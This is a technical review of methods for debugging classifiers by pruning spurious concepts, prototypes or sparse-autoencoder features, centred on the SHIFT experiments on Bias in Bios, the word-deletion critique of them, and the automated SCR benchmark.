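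Several features of the study probably helped the participants. They knew the field, had only ten concepts to read and knew which class to examine. Every model had a fault in that class, so the study could not measure the harm people might do by pruning a sound model. The shifts were also artificial, with the spurious object in every training image of the class, which is when outside knowledge is most useful. The 270 edits cover only nine models, so it is hard to say how typical the average gain is.

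The study also had no realistic automated baseline. Random pruning ignores what the concepts mean, while the greedy rule and fine-tuning both need data from the test domain. A language model could have chosen from the same ten concept names, or a simple rule could have ranked them by similarity to the class name. The results are good evidence that people can choose well from a short list, but they don't show that a person has to do the choosing.

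### Disabling features of text classifiers

Two years earlier, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, had let people disable unnamed features in text classifiers. Each network ended in 30 features. For each feature, the researchers showed ten crowd workers a word cloud of the phrases that activated it, and the workers chose the class that the cloud fitted, or neither. If the majority's choice differed from the class that the feature supported in the network, the researchers disabled the feature. They then retrained the final layer on the original data. The workers did not know which class the feature supported, so this could not influence their choices.

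The first experiment tested whether such judgements were informative, using restaurant reviews and a deliberately small training set of 500 examples. Performance was measured by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is averaged over the classes. Disabling the ten features workers rated best lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten they rated worst raised it to 0.743. In a second task, sorting product reviews into four categories, even the worst-rated features were slightly useful.

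The ratings were much less informative for a different kind of network, a bidirectional LSTM. Disabling the ten features rated in the middle did more damage than disabling the ten rated best. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds described these features badly, which would lead even careful people to choose poorly.

The goal of the second experiment was to reduce gender bias. One task was to tell surgeons from nurses in a subset of Bias in Bios, and the other was to detect abusive language in a dataset known to make classifiers treat harmless texts about women as abusive. Each gap in the table below is the sum of the absolute differences between the overall error rate and the error rates for texts about women and about men, so zero is best.

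| | Original | Disabled by the crowd | Disabled by one annotator under a stricter rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies: false-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies: false-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Biographies: macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive language: false-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive language: false-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
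| Abusive language: macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The crowd's pruning reduced bias on the biographies but increased it on abusive language. The instructions told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class, but many features mixed gender with the task. Workers kept features such as "She supervises nursing students" and "these girls are terrible" because the first does fit nursing and the second is abusive. Disabling the other features and retraining the final layer may have made the classifier depend more on these mixed ones.

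The stricter rule was to disable every feature whose main phrases included a gendered word, even if they were also relevant to the task. This removed 18 of the abuse classifier's 30 features, while the crowd had removed 12, and lowered macro F1 by 4 points. It reduced both gaps, although on a second abuse dataset the false-positive gap stayed about the same. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues introduced this rule only after examining what the crowd had left in place, and they also changed the annotator. Even so, the definition of an irrelevant feature seems to have mattered at least as much as who applied it.

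The third experiment resembles the MetaShift tests more closely. The classifier learned to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in old newsgroups, where the names of frequent posters such as Keith and Schneider predicted the label. The crowd's votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts, so a developer who had tested the edit only on newsgroup posts would have rejected it.

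For sentiment classifiers trained on clothing reviews, the improvement on other kinds of reviews was smaller. The crowd disabled six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews without being the reason they are positive. Most of the other features were already relevant, so there was less to fix.

### Forbidding a prototype

In *part-prototype networks*, the units are learned prototypes, each matched to a patch of a training image. The network scores a class by how closely parts of a new image resemble that class's prototypes. A person can look at the patches and see that one prototype shows a bird's head and another shows only branches.

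Deleting the branches may not help for long. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, point out that if training continues, another prototype can learn the branches again. If only the final layer is retrained, the remaining prototypes may be too poor to support a good classifier, because the network had relied mainly on the deleted one. Their method, ProtoPDebug, instead stores an example of each rejected patch and adds a *forgetting loss* to the training objective:

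$$\ell_{\mathrm{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}^y,\ f \in \mathcal{F}_y} \mathrm{act}(p, f).$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{P}^y$ the prototypes of class $y$, and $\mathcal{F}_y$ the patches forbidden for that class. The activation measures similarity:

$$\mathrm{act}(p,f) = \log(\lVert p-f\rVert^2 + 1) - \log(\lVert p-f\rVert^2 + \epsilon).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a prototype identical to a forbidden patch has an activation of 9.2. The activation falls to 0.69 at a squared distance of 1 and to 0.22 at 4. The loss uses the maximum activation in each class, so training keeps pushing away whichever of the class's prototypes is closest to a forbidden patch. A matching *remembering loss* favors prototypes that stay close to patches the person has approved.

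Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species. They added a coloured square to every training image of three of the species. With just one example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained without squares. A competing method, which needs people to mark the irrelevant pixels in individual images, did not match that network even when every training image was marked. However, ProtoPDebug sometimes picked up the water in the background, which had not been forbidden.

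An online experiment with laypeople followed, using five species whose backgrounds were especially misleading. In each round, ten new participants saw highlighted patches and decided whether each covered part of the bird or only the background. A patch counted as spurious if 80% of them called it background. Participants took 6 seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. After the first correction, the network stopped using most of the rejected branches and sky but began to use the sea for one species. After two rounds of corrections, participants had no further objections. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, with nearly all the improvement in three of the five species.

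Agreement was high partly because the question was simple. Bontempelli and colleagues had already decided that backgrounds were irrelevant to the task, so participants only had to recognise a bird, and a program that outlines birds could have done much of this work. The result is therefore weaker evidence about human selection than the post-hoc CBM study, in which participants had to judge relevance themselves.

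Bontempelli and colleagues also applied the method to chest X-rays, where classifiers for COVID-19 are known to rely on annotations and other traces of how the image was made. F1 on data from other sources rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement, but the classifier was still poor. The feedback came from inside the laboratory, so the result does not show how well clinicians or laypeople would choose what to remove.

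### Corrections on medical images

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method, switching prototypes off without further training. PIP-Net is a part-prototype network with a sparse final layer, so each class score is the sum of points from a few image parts. If the model finds no relevant part, every score stays at zero and it abstains.

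Nauta and colleagues used ISIC skin-lesion data in which half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained coloured calibration patches. Their model correctly identified 67.0% of malignant lesions, but only 9.1% when a coloured patch was pasted into the same images. They found 43 prototypes that responded to the patches and set those prototypes' weights to zero. The edited model identified 65.7% of malignant lesions with the pasted patches and 69.3% without them, while accuracy on the full test set fell only from 94.1% to 93.5%.

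This is strong evidence for removal, but Nauta and colleagues selected the prototypes automatically, using existing masks that show where the patches are. They counted a prototype as spurious if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped with a mask. They note that a person could have reviewed the prototypes instead, since the model used only 119 of them. That seems plausible, but the person would have had to know that the patches were irrelevant, which the mask-based method assumes.

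They did select prototypes by eye on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence for a fracture, 20 responded only to one view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. Such patients often have a broken hip, so the view is a good predictor, but it is not visual evidence of a fracture. With these prototypes disabled, the model abstained on about half of the images with that view, giving them zero scores. Abstaining is safer than guessing, but here it leaves many of the patients most likely to have a fracture without an answer. Whether disabling the prototypes is an improvement depends on whether the hospital wants a model that detects fractures in the image or one that estimates risk from all available information.

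PIP-Net has not worked as well on other medical tasks. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) tested it on chest X-rays with 14 possible labels and got meaningful predictions for only two, "no finding" and the presence of support devices. A reviewer could not fix the predictions for the other twelve, because the model had learned nothing useful about them.

### Later changes to removal

Later work has mostly kept the idea of rejecting concepts but changed what happens next. Setting a weight to zero leaves the other weights where they were, although they were trained to work alongside the removed one. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the weights that the model would have had if the concept had never been there. For the final layer, the estimate is

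$$\bar f = \hat f - H^{-1}\sum_{l} G_l.$$

Here $\hat f$ stands for the old weights, and $G_l$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $l$, computed with the concept removed. The gradients give the direction in which retraining would move the weights, and the inverse of the curvature matrix $H$ determines how far. This avoids retraining the model. Hu and colleagues make a similar correction to the part of the model that predicts the concepts.

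But the method approximates retraining on the original data, so it may have the same problem that Enouen and Galhotra found with retraining on skewed data, where other concepts take over the role of the removed one. To solve this, they retrain on reweighted data after removing the concept.

*FIND* also had a problem that better removal cannot solve. When one feature responds to both gender and abuse, a person can only keep both or remove both. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested combining their method with representations that separate such patterns, and warned that human effort grows with the number of features. Their networks had 30, while the language model BERT has 768 before its final layer. Sparse autoencoders try to separate the patterns by producing more features, but that leaves far more than a person could review one by one, so an algorithm has to shorten the list first.

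## An expert case study: trimming sparse autoencoder features by hand

In SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), the editing method of Marks and colleagues, an algorithm lists the SAE features that most affect a classifier's performance on its training data. A person judges which of them are irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT ablates those. Retraining on the same data can then repair any damage. For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model made for research, the algorithm had to search more than half a million features, about 33,000 in each of 16 SAEs in different parts of the network.

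### Making the list

The algorithm measures each feature's *indirect effect*, which is how much the model's output changes when one alters that feature and lets the rest of the network respond. Let $m$ be a number computed from the output and $a$ the feature's activation. For two inputs, Marks and colleagues define the effect as

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x_{\text{clean}},x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\,|\,\mathrm{do}(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

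The "do" means the model processes the clean input while the researcher sets $a$ to its value on the other input. For example, the clean input could be "The teacher" and the other "The teachers", with $m$ measuring how much more likely the model rates "are" than "is" as the next word. A feature with a large effect then helps determine which verb the model predicts.

Biographies do not come in such pairs, so SHIFT sets the activation to zero instead:

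$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x) = m\big(x\,|\,\mathrm{do}(a=0)\big) - m(x).$$

Here $m$ is the classifier's loss, $-\log C(y|x)$, where $C(y|x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature.

Computing this exactly would require a separate run of the model for every feature on every biography. *Attribution patching* avoids this by assuming that the loss changes along a straight line as the activation falls to zero:

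$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a=a(x)}\,\big(0-a(x)\big).$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slope $\nabla_a m$ for all features at once. But the slope at the starting point can give a poor estimate of ablation's effect. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-a})$, and $a$ is 3. The probability is 95% with the feature and 50% without it, so ablation raises the loss by 0.64. Attribution patching estimates an increase of only 0.14, because the probability is already close to 1 at $a=3$ and the loss is almost flat there.

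A second approximation, based on *integrated gradients*, averages the slope over $N=10$ points along the way:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a m\big|_{a=\alpha a(x)}\,\big(0-a(x)\big), \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9\}.$$

In the example, integrated gradients gives 0.71, much closer to the true value. It takes more compute because it needs ten slopes, and it cannot process two features in parallel if one feeds into the other. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated effects in some of the earliest parts of the network, so they used integrated gradients.

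They then added up each feature's effects over all the words in a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average was above 0.1 in absolute value. A higher threshold would have given the reviewers less to read but left out more of what the classifier used.

### Professors and nurses

The experiment used only the professors and nurses from Bias in Bios. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier averaged Pythia's activations over the words of a biography and passed the average to a linear layer, the *head*. Marks and colleagues trained only the head.

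On the test data, the original classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time. If one reads "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man", it got the gender right 87.4% of the time. With four groups of equal size, these two figures determine how well the classifier did on each half of the data. If $P$ is the profession accuracy and $G$ the gender accuracy, both in percent, then accuracy is

- $P + G - 50$ on male professors and female nurses, who match the pattern in the training data, and
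- $P - G + 50$ on female professors and male nurses, who break it.

For the original classifier, this gives 99.3% and 24.5%. It was mainly a gender classifier.

Attribution alone could not identify the spurious features. It ranks features by how much they help on the training data, where a feature for "she" and a feature for "nurse" can both help, so a person had to tell them apart.

Marks and colleagues judged each feature by the passages of general text that activated it and the words it promoted. They removed a feature that promoted "husband" and "née", and kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Many features detected gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and kept the other 12.

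General text helps here because it mentions many women who aren't nurses, so a reviewer can see that a feature responds to "she" in any context. This would be less obvious from biographies in which every "she" is a nurse. The text needs no labels, so SHIFT still doesn't need labelled disambiguating data. SHIFT gets around the impossibility result for purely statistical rules because the reviewer knows that gender is not part of the task.

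These features were also unusually easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8, the 30 SAE features that mattered most for the biography task averaged 81.5, and the 30 most influential neurons averaged 36.0.

### Results on Pythia

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives. *Concept bottleneck probing* starts from 20 keywords, ten for each profession, such as "triage" and "dissertation". It measures each biography's similarity to these words inside the model and trains a new head on only those 20 scores. The two *skylines* use oracle selection. One removes the 55 SAE features that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced data, and the other removes the 55 neurons that contribute most. The full oracle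 is a classifier trained on balanced data with correct labels.

| Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy (ideal: 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Random SAE features ablated | 61.8% | 24.4% | 87.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
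| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

SHIFT removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender, and retraining brought the classifier close to the oracle. Concept bottleneck probing also did fairly well, considering that a person only had to write down 20 words. The person chooses what to keep instead of what to remove. Because this method always trains a new head, the fair comparison is with retrained SHIFT, which beat it by about 10 points on average and 21 on the worst group. The keywords may have leaked some gender information. For example, a language model may associate "nurse" with women.

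Marks and colleagues also tried to choose neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Better judgement would not have helped much. The neuron skyline used the test distribution to choose which neurons to remove, and the classifier still had a strong gender bias, because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession.

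### Why hand selection matched the oracle

The hand-picked features and the feature skyline both reach 88.5% average accuracy, but the hand-picked features have higher worst-group accuracy (76.0% versus 62.9%). This seems surprising at first, because the skyline used labelled test data that the reviewers did not have.

Part of the explanation is that the skyline ranks features only by their effect on gender accuracy, without accounting for what their removal does to profession accuracy. It may therefore remove a feature that responds to both gender and nursing, even when the classifier needs that feature to recognise nurses. A reviewer who sees it activate mostly on nursing words would keep it. The skyline also scores features separately, so it can miss how they work in combination.

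Both methods removed 55 features from the same list of 67, so at least 43 of the removed features were the same. The methods could differ only in which 12 features they kept, which makes their tie on average accuracy less surprising.

The advantage on the worst group is also doubtful, because the skyline's three figures are inconsistent. With a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3%, the formula above gives 84.2% on female professors and male nurses combined. Even if one of these groups were at 100%, the other would be at 68.4%, and the remaining two groups must both be higher than that. If the four groups are equal in size, the worst group therefore cannot be at 62.9%. Perhaps that figure came from a different run or sample. If the other two figures are right, hand selection was ahead on the worst group by at most 7.6 points and may not have been ahead at all.

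The random baseline also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reviewers' judgement and how much from the algorithm that made the list. Ablating random features had almost no effect, which suggests that Marks and colleagues drew them from the whole dictionary, where most features are inactive on any given text. A harder test would have been to ablate 55 features drawn at random from the list of 67, since on average 45 of them would have been features the reviewers also removed. Ablating all 67 would have been another useful comparison.

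### The selectors were the authors

Marks and colleagues did the feature inspection themselves. They knew how SAEs work and, having built the dataset, knew that gender was the spurious feature. They only had to recognise which features related to gender, whereas the 30 participants in the post-hoc CBM study had to work out what was wrong with each model.

This matters for one of the main claims made for SHIFT, that it works even if nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. The method doesn't require that knowledge, but this experiment didn't test what happens without it. A reviewer who had never heard of the gender problem would probably have noticed it, because so many features responded to pronouns and names, so a subtler signal would be a harder test.

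The experiment also gives only one set of judgements for each model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks. The researchers who rated interpretability often mistakenly described a feature by its topic ("text about politics") and overlooked its grammatical role ("plural nouns"). A reviewer who did this on the biographies could take a female-pronoun feature to be about medicine if its example passages happened to be about hospitals.

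### A larger model

The version of the paper published at ICLR 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, for which SAEs were already available. The list had 46 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 43 of them irrelevant.

| Gemma-2-2B | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy (ideal: 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 67.7% | 18.2% | 81.9% |
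| Random SAE features ablated | 67.3% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.2% | 86.7% | 50.1% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 92.9% | 52.4% |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1% | 5.6% | 84.3% |
| Feature skyline | 80.8% | 56.7% | 53.7% |
| Oracle | 95.0% | 93.1% | 50.6% |

Here ablation alone removed the gender bias but left a poor classifier. By the formula above, accuracy was 77.5% on the biographies that match the training pattern and 74.5% on those that break it, so gender hardly mattered any more. But accuracy on one group was only 50.0%. Given the averages, this group must have been either the female professors or the male nurses, and accuracy on the other must have been about 99%. The edited classifier was probably predicting one profession too often.

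Ablating a spurious feature can make a classifier give everyone the same label. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points for being a woman and 1 point for nursing words, subtracts 1.5, and classifies the person as a nurse if the result is positive and as a professor otherwise. In the training data, female nurses score 1.5 and male professors score −1.5, so every label is correct. After the gender feature is ablated, nurses score −0.5 and professors still score −1.5. The scores now depend only on profession, but all are negative, so the classifier labels everyone a professor. Retraining can fix this by reducing the amount subtracted.

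On Gemma, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 92.9%, and gender accuracy stayed close to 50%. In the image experiments of Enouen and Galhotra and of Tong and colleagues, by contrast, models retrained on skewed data recovered the rejected information through other concepts. SHIFT had removed the gender features before their signal reached the head, and words like "patient" and "university" probably made it easy to tell nurses from professors without using other signs of gender. If the professions had been more similar, the head might have relied more on those signs.

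The reviewers' judgement affected the choice of features even less than it did on Pythia, because they kept only three of the 46. Any other set of 43 features to remove would differ from theirs by at most three features, but the feature skyline still did 4.8 points better than hand selection on average. A few mistakes can evidently hurt performance noticeably when there's no retraining afterwards.

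The list left out features that are active mainly on the marker that opens each text. These features can have large effects, but the words they promote reveal little about their function. Marks and colleagues left them in place and also excluded them from the skyline. Because these features were not on the list, reviewers could not have found any gender information they might have carried.

The severity of the original bias was also partly a choice. Many layers of Gemma did equally well on the training task, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the layer where the classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They did not use that data to choose any other setting. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, trained similar classifiers on Gemma and found that they relied mainly on profession.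 Before any edit, their classifier for professors and nurses was 86% accurate on profession and 64% accurate on gender. They also found that batch size and learning rate affected which signal the classifier picked up. The gain on Gemma therefore shows what SHIFT can do for a badly biased classifier, and a typical one might have needed it less.

### Deleting the words instead

In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hua (2025) argues that the biography task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Hua starts with the features at the embedding layer, where the model has turned each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector but has not yet combined it with its context. A feature there can respond to the word "she", but not to anything computed from the rest of the biography. Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues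 removed from Pythia were at this layer.

| Features ablated, without retraining | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

The ten embedding features alone gave about 89% of the gain in average accuracy and 93% of the gain on the worst group. Karvonen and colleagues had already found a similar result, with 86% accuracy from the embedding features and 88% from the full set.

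The other 45 features alone also gave most of the gain in average accuracy. The two contributions overlap because later features get much of their gender information from the embeddings, so one can block the same signal at either point. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single SAE of a newer type at layer 4, the layer that feeds the head. SHIFT can therefore work without embedding features, but the later features may still mostly just pass on which pronouns appeared in the text.

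If the signal is mostly in a few words, one can delete them. Hua removed pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the same skewed selection of male professors and female nurses. Without SAEs, attribution or inspection of features, a head on layer 1 of Pythia reached 93.7% accuracy on average and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining (93.1% and 89.0%).

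But the choice of layer made a large difference. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion reached 86.5%, well below retrained SHIFT. Marks and colleagues had chosen their layer by its accuracy on data with the same skew as the training set. In the post, Hua gives no reason for choosing layer 1. If Hua chose it for its accuracy on the balanced data, the baseline had an advantage that SHIFT did not.

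A further experiment suggests that the task hardly needs a language model at all. Hua trained a classifier directly on the averaged word embeddings of a different model, before any further processing. After deletion of the gendered words, it reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. (The edited classifier's lead over the oracle is probably chance, since Hua reports it for one particular random seed.)

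De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns left much of the gender gap in place. Their result seems to differ from this one because their classifier had to distinguish 28 occupations, some of them much alike, and they measured differences between women and men within each one. Professors and nurses write about such different things that a classifier without pronouns would gain little accuracy from weaker signs of gender.

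The word-deletion baseline still depends on human choice, because someone has to know that gender is irrelevant and decide which words express it. It replaces the expert's inspection of 67 features, and on this task that inspection brought no clear benefit over deleting a short list of words.

### What remains of the case for SHIFT

In a reply below the post, Marks agreed with the main criticism that, on this task, a simpler method with access to the same information can match SHIFT. He distinguished between showing that a method works as intended and showing that it beats simpler ones. The experiment showed that SHIFT works as intended, since ablation might have left enough gender information for the retrained head to relearn the bias, and it did not. But the word-deletion result refuted the claim that SHIFT beats simpler methods on this task.

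One could argue that word deletion happened to suit this task and that SHIFT should still work where deletion fails, but Marks considered this argument "a bit shaky". If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it might also fail where deletion does. He saw very weak evidence that SHIFT did more than this in the results without embedding features and in those on Gemma, where SHIFT had used no embedding SAE. The evidence is weak because features in later layers can also respond to single words.

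Marks also mentioned a smaller advantage, that SHIFT can expose a spurious correlation nobody has noticed, while word deletion requires knowing about it beforehand. This seems right in principle, because a developer who has never thought about gender will not delete pronouns but may be alarmed to find that most of the influential features respond to them. However, the reviewers in this experiment already knew what they were looking for, so it doesn't show how often an uninformed reviewer would discover such a correlation. In another discussion, Marks was unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations. He was more impressed that SHIFT could remove a known one without labelled data to isolate it, though word deletion also does this on the biographies.

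The two methods should give different results when the spurious feature is not tied to particular words. For example, a classifier might rely on a confident tone. A person could recognise that tone in a well-separated SAE feature but could not delete it from the text. Hua proposes tests of this kind, such as improving classifiers that detect deception, or making reward models (which score a language model's answers during training) reward flattery less. SHIFT would have to beat word deletion and ordinary linear classifiers on such tests by enough to justify training SAEs.

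Marks suggested a more modest test on Amazon reviews, where the two signals are the product category and whether the review is positive. Karvonen and colleagues had already used these reviews in an automated version of SHIFT that replaces the expert with a language model or a statistical rule. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark adapted from SHIFT to compare SAEs. But neither the reviews nor the benchmark can show whether trimming is better than deleting words unless someone also runs the deletion baseline on them.

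## Automated benchmarks: a language model or a probe in place of the expert

Reading dozens of features by hand is too slow for comparing many SAEs, so Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT and turned it into a test of SAE quality, *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR). A good SAE should keep gender and profession in separate features, so ablating the gender features should repair a biased classifier without making it worse at recognising professions. They designed SCR to measure SAEs rather than to improve on existing debiasing methods, but the results are also evidence about automated selectors.

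### Ranking the features

In SCR, the classifier is a linear probe on one layer of the language model, and the SAE usually sits at the same layer. Each feature then affects the probe's score linearly, so there is no need for the gradient approximations in SHIFT. For a feature $a$ and a concept $c$, the attribution score is

$$I(a,c) = (d_a\cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}}).$$

Here $d_a$ is the feature's direction, $P$ is the weight vector of the probe for $c$, and the two averages are the feature's mean activations on texts with and without the concept. If $d_a \cdot P$ is 0.5 and the concept is "woman", a feature with a mean activation of 2.0 on women's biographies and 0.2 on men's gets a score of 0.9. A feature with a mean of 3.0 on both gets zero because it doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

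### Selection by a language model

The version closest to SHIFT starts with the features that have the highest absolute attribution to the biased classifier. Gender and profession coincide in that classifier's training data, so these features can relate to either one. For each feature, an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gets the five passages that activate it most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five words that it promotes most. The judge then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each of several concepts, such as gender, professor and nurse. SCR ablates the features that the judge rates as unrelated to the concept the classifier should use.

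The judge often gave a score of 0 to features that were related to a concept, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as related. They also refined the prompt on 60 examples that they had labelled by hand, until the judge agreed moderately with people. They instructed the judge to rate a feature as unrelated to every concept if it could find no coherent description. The ablation rule therefore removes a feature that strongly affects the classifier but that the judge cannot describe coherently, even if the classifier needs it to recognise professions.

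The judge's task is easier than finding an unknown fault, because it is given the names of the concepts and only has to recognise them. It does not decide whether gender should influence the classifier, and on Gemma-2-2B the benchmark even reverses the roles of gender and profession. The Gemma classifiers relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues removed profession and measured how much better the classifier became at predicting gender.

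| Model and professions | Signal removed | Accuracy on the removed signal | Accuracy on the other signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, professors and nurses | Gender | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architects and journalists | Gender | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professors and nurses | Profession | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architects and journalists | Profession | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

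These are the best results from any of the SAEs tested, so a developer who had to pick an SAE in advance would probably do worse. But they show that automated trimming can change which signal a classifier uses, in either direction.

### Selection by a probe, and the labels it needs

The other selector uses a probe instead of a language model. The probe is trained to predict the spurious signal, here gender, and the selector ablates the features with the highest absolute attribution to that probe. With stored activations, this takes seconds.

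However, it needs gender labels, which SHIFT does not need, and they must come from texts where gender and profession do not always coincide. In SHIFT's training data, the gender labels coincide with the profession labels, so a gender probe trained on them would be another copy of the biased classifier.

Suppose a feature for nursing has a mean activation of 2 on nurses' biographies and 0 on professors'. In balanced data, half of each gender are nurses, so the feature averages 1 for both women and men, and its attribution to gender is zero. In the skewed data, all the women are nurses and all the men are professors, so the feature averages 2 for women and 0 for men, and the attribution formula makes it look like a gender feature.

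Karvonen and colleagues note that this selector corresponds to the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues, which is oracle selection. Anyone with balanced biographies labeled for both profession and gender could train a new classifier on them instead. The probe would be more useful if the gender labels came from other data. For example, a developer could train it on biographies of architects and journalists, then use it to choose which features to remove from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses.

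### The normalised score

SCR reports how much of the possible improvement the ablation achieved:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. In the hand-trimming experiment on Pythia-70M, these were 61.9%, 88.5% and 93.0%, so

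$$S = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} \approx 0.86.$$

The features that Marks and colleagues chose by hand closed 86% of the gap. On Gemma, hand selection closed only 30% of the gap and the feature skyline 48%, both without retraining. A low automated score on Gemma therefore does not by itself show that a person would have chosen better.

The score uses only average accuracy, so an edit could score well even if it left the classifier inaccurate on one group. On Pythia, the feature skyline also scores 0.86, although its reported worst-group accuracy was lower than that of hand selection.

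### What the correlation of 0.81 shows

Karvonen and colleagues computed SCR scores for many SAEs with and without filtering by the judge, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. An SAE that does well under one version therefore usually does well under the other. This supports leaving out the judge when ranking SAEs, which makes the test faster and cheaper.

The correlation of 0.81 is much weaker evidence about how well the judge selects features. A correlation ignores the level of the scores. If three SAEs scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 without the judge and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with it, the correlation would be perfect even though the judge had halved the benefit of every edit. The correlation also doesn't show that the two versions removed the same features, and it leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. Most importantly, no person selected features for these SAEs, so the correlation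 can't show whether the judge would match a person.

The judge did matter in a companion test by Karvonen and colleagues, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). TPP trains a probe for each of several classes, ablates the features that matter most to one class, and checks that the other probes keep working. Without the judge, an SAE with random, untrained weights did relatively well on this test. About 9,000 of its features were active at once in a space of only 2,304 dimensions, so its features could affect a probe without meaning anything. A selector can detect this problem by reading the passages, but not from numerical effects alone.

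### Low scores on Pythia

Later studies have mostly used the label-based selector, and some of their scores are far below 0.86. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs on Pythia-70M and ablated the 20 features with the highest attribution to gender. The table shows their normalised scores.

| | Professor, nurse | Architect, journalist | Surgeon, psychologist | Attorney, teacher |
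| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large SAE | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Eight SAEs with different starting weights | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Eight SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones missed | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

If the gap were as wide as in the hand-trimming experiment, the best of these scores would correspond to a gain of about two percentage points. Marks and colleagues removed 55 features from SAEs in many parts of the network, while Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 from a single layer. But the single layer can't be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% accuracy there with one SAE of a newer type.

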